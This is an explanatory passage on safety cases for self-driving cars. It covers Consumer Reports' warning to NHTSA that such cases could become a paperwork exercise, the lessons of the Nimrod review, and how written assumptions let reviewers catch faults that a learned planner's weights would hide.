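In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) supports requiring safety cases but warns that without independent review they could become a "documentation exercise" in which only the manufacturer decides whether its cars are safe enough. It also wants NHTSA to explain how a manufacturer would show that its cars match a careful driver, and to collect data on miles driven as well as crashes.

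In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that people had treated the aircraft's safety case as a paperwork exercise because they already assumed the aircraft was safe. Developers of a planner that has driven well for millions of miles could easily make the same mistake.

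Supporters reply that writing the argument down lets reviewers see its assumptions. The branch for the crossing depends on the car being able to brake at 4 metres per second squared, and a reviewer could object that it can't brake that hard on icy streets. The engineers would then have to exclude ice from the ODD or lower the speed. A learned planner may depend on the same assumption, but nobody could find it by reading the planner's weights.

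The reply is convincing if someone with the authority to stop a release reads the argument looking for faults. Even then, the reviewer may overlook a missing claim. If Waymo's engineers had written the claim "the car stays stopped while a school bus is loading" and noted that it depended on the prediction method, changing that method would have been a clear reason to repeat the test.
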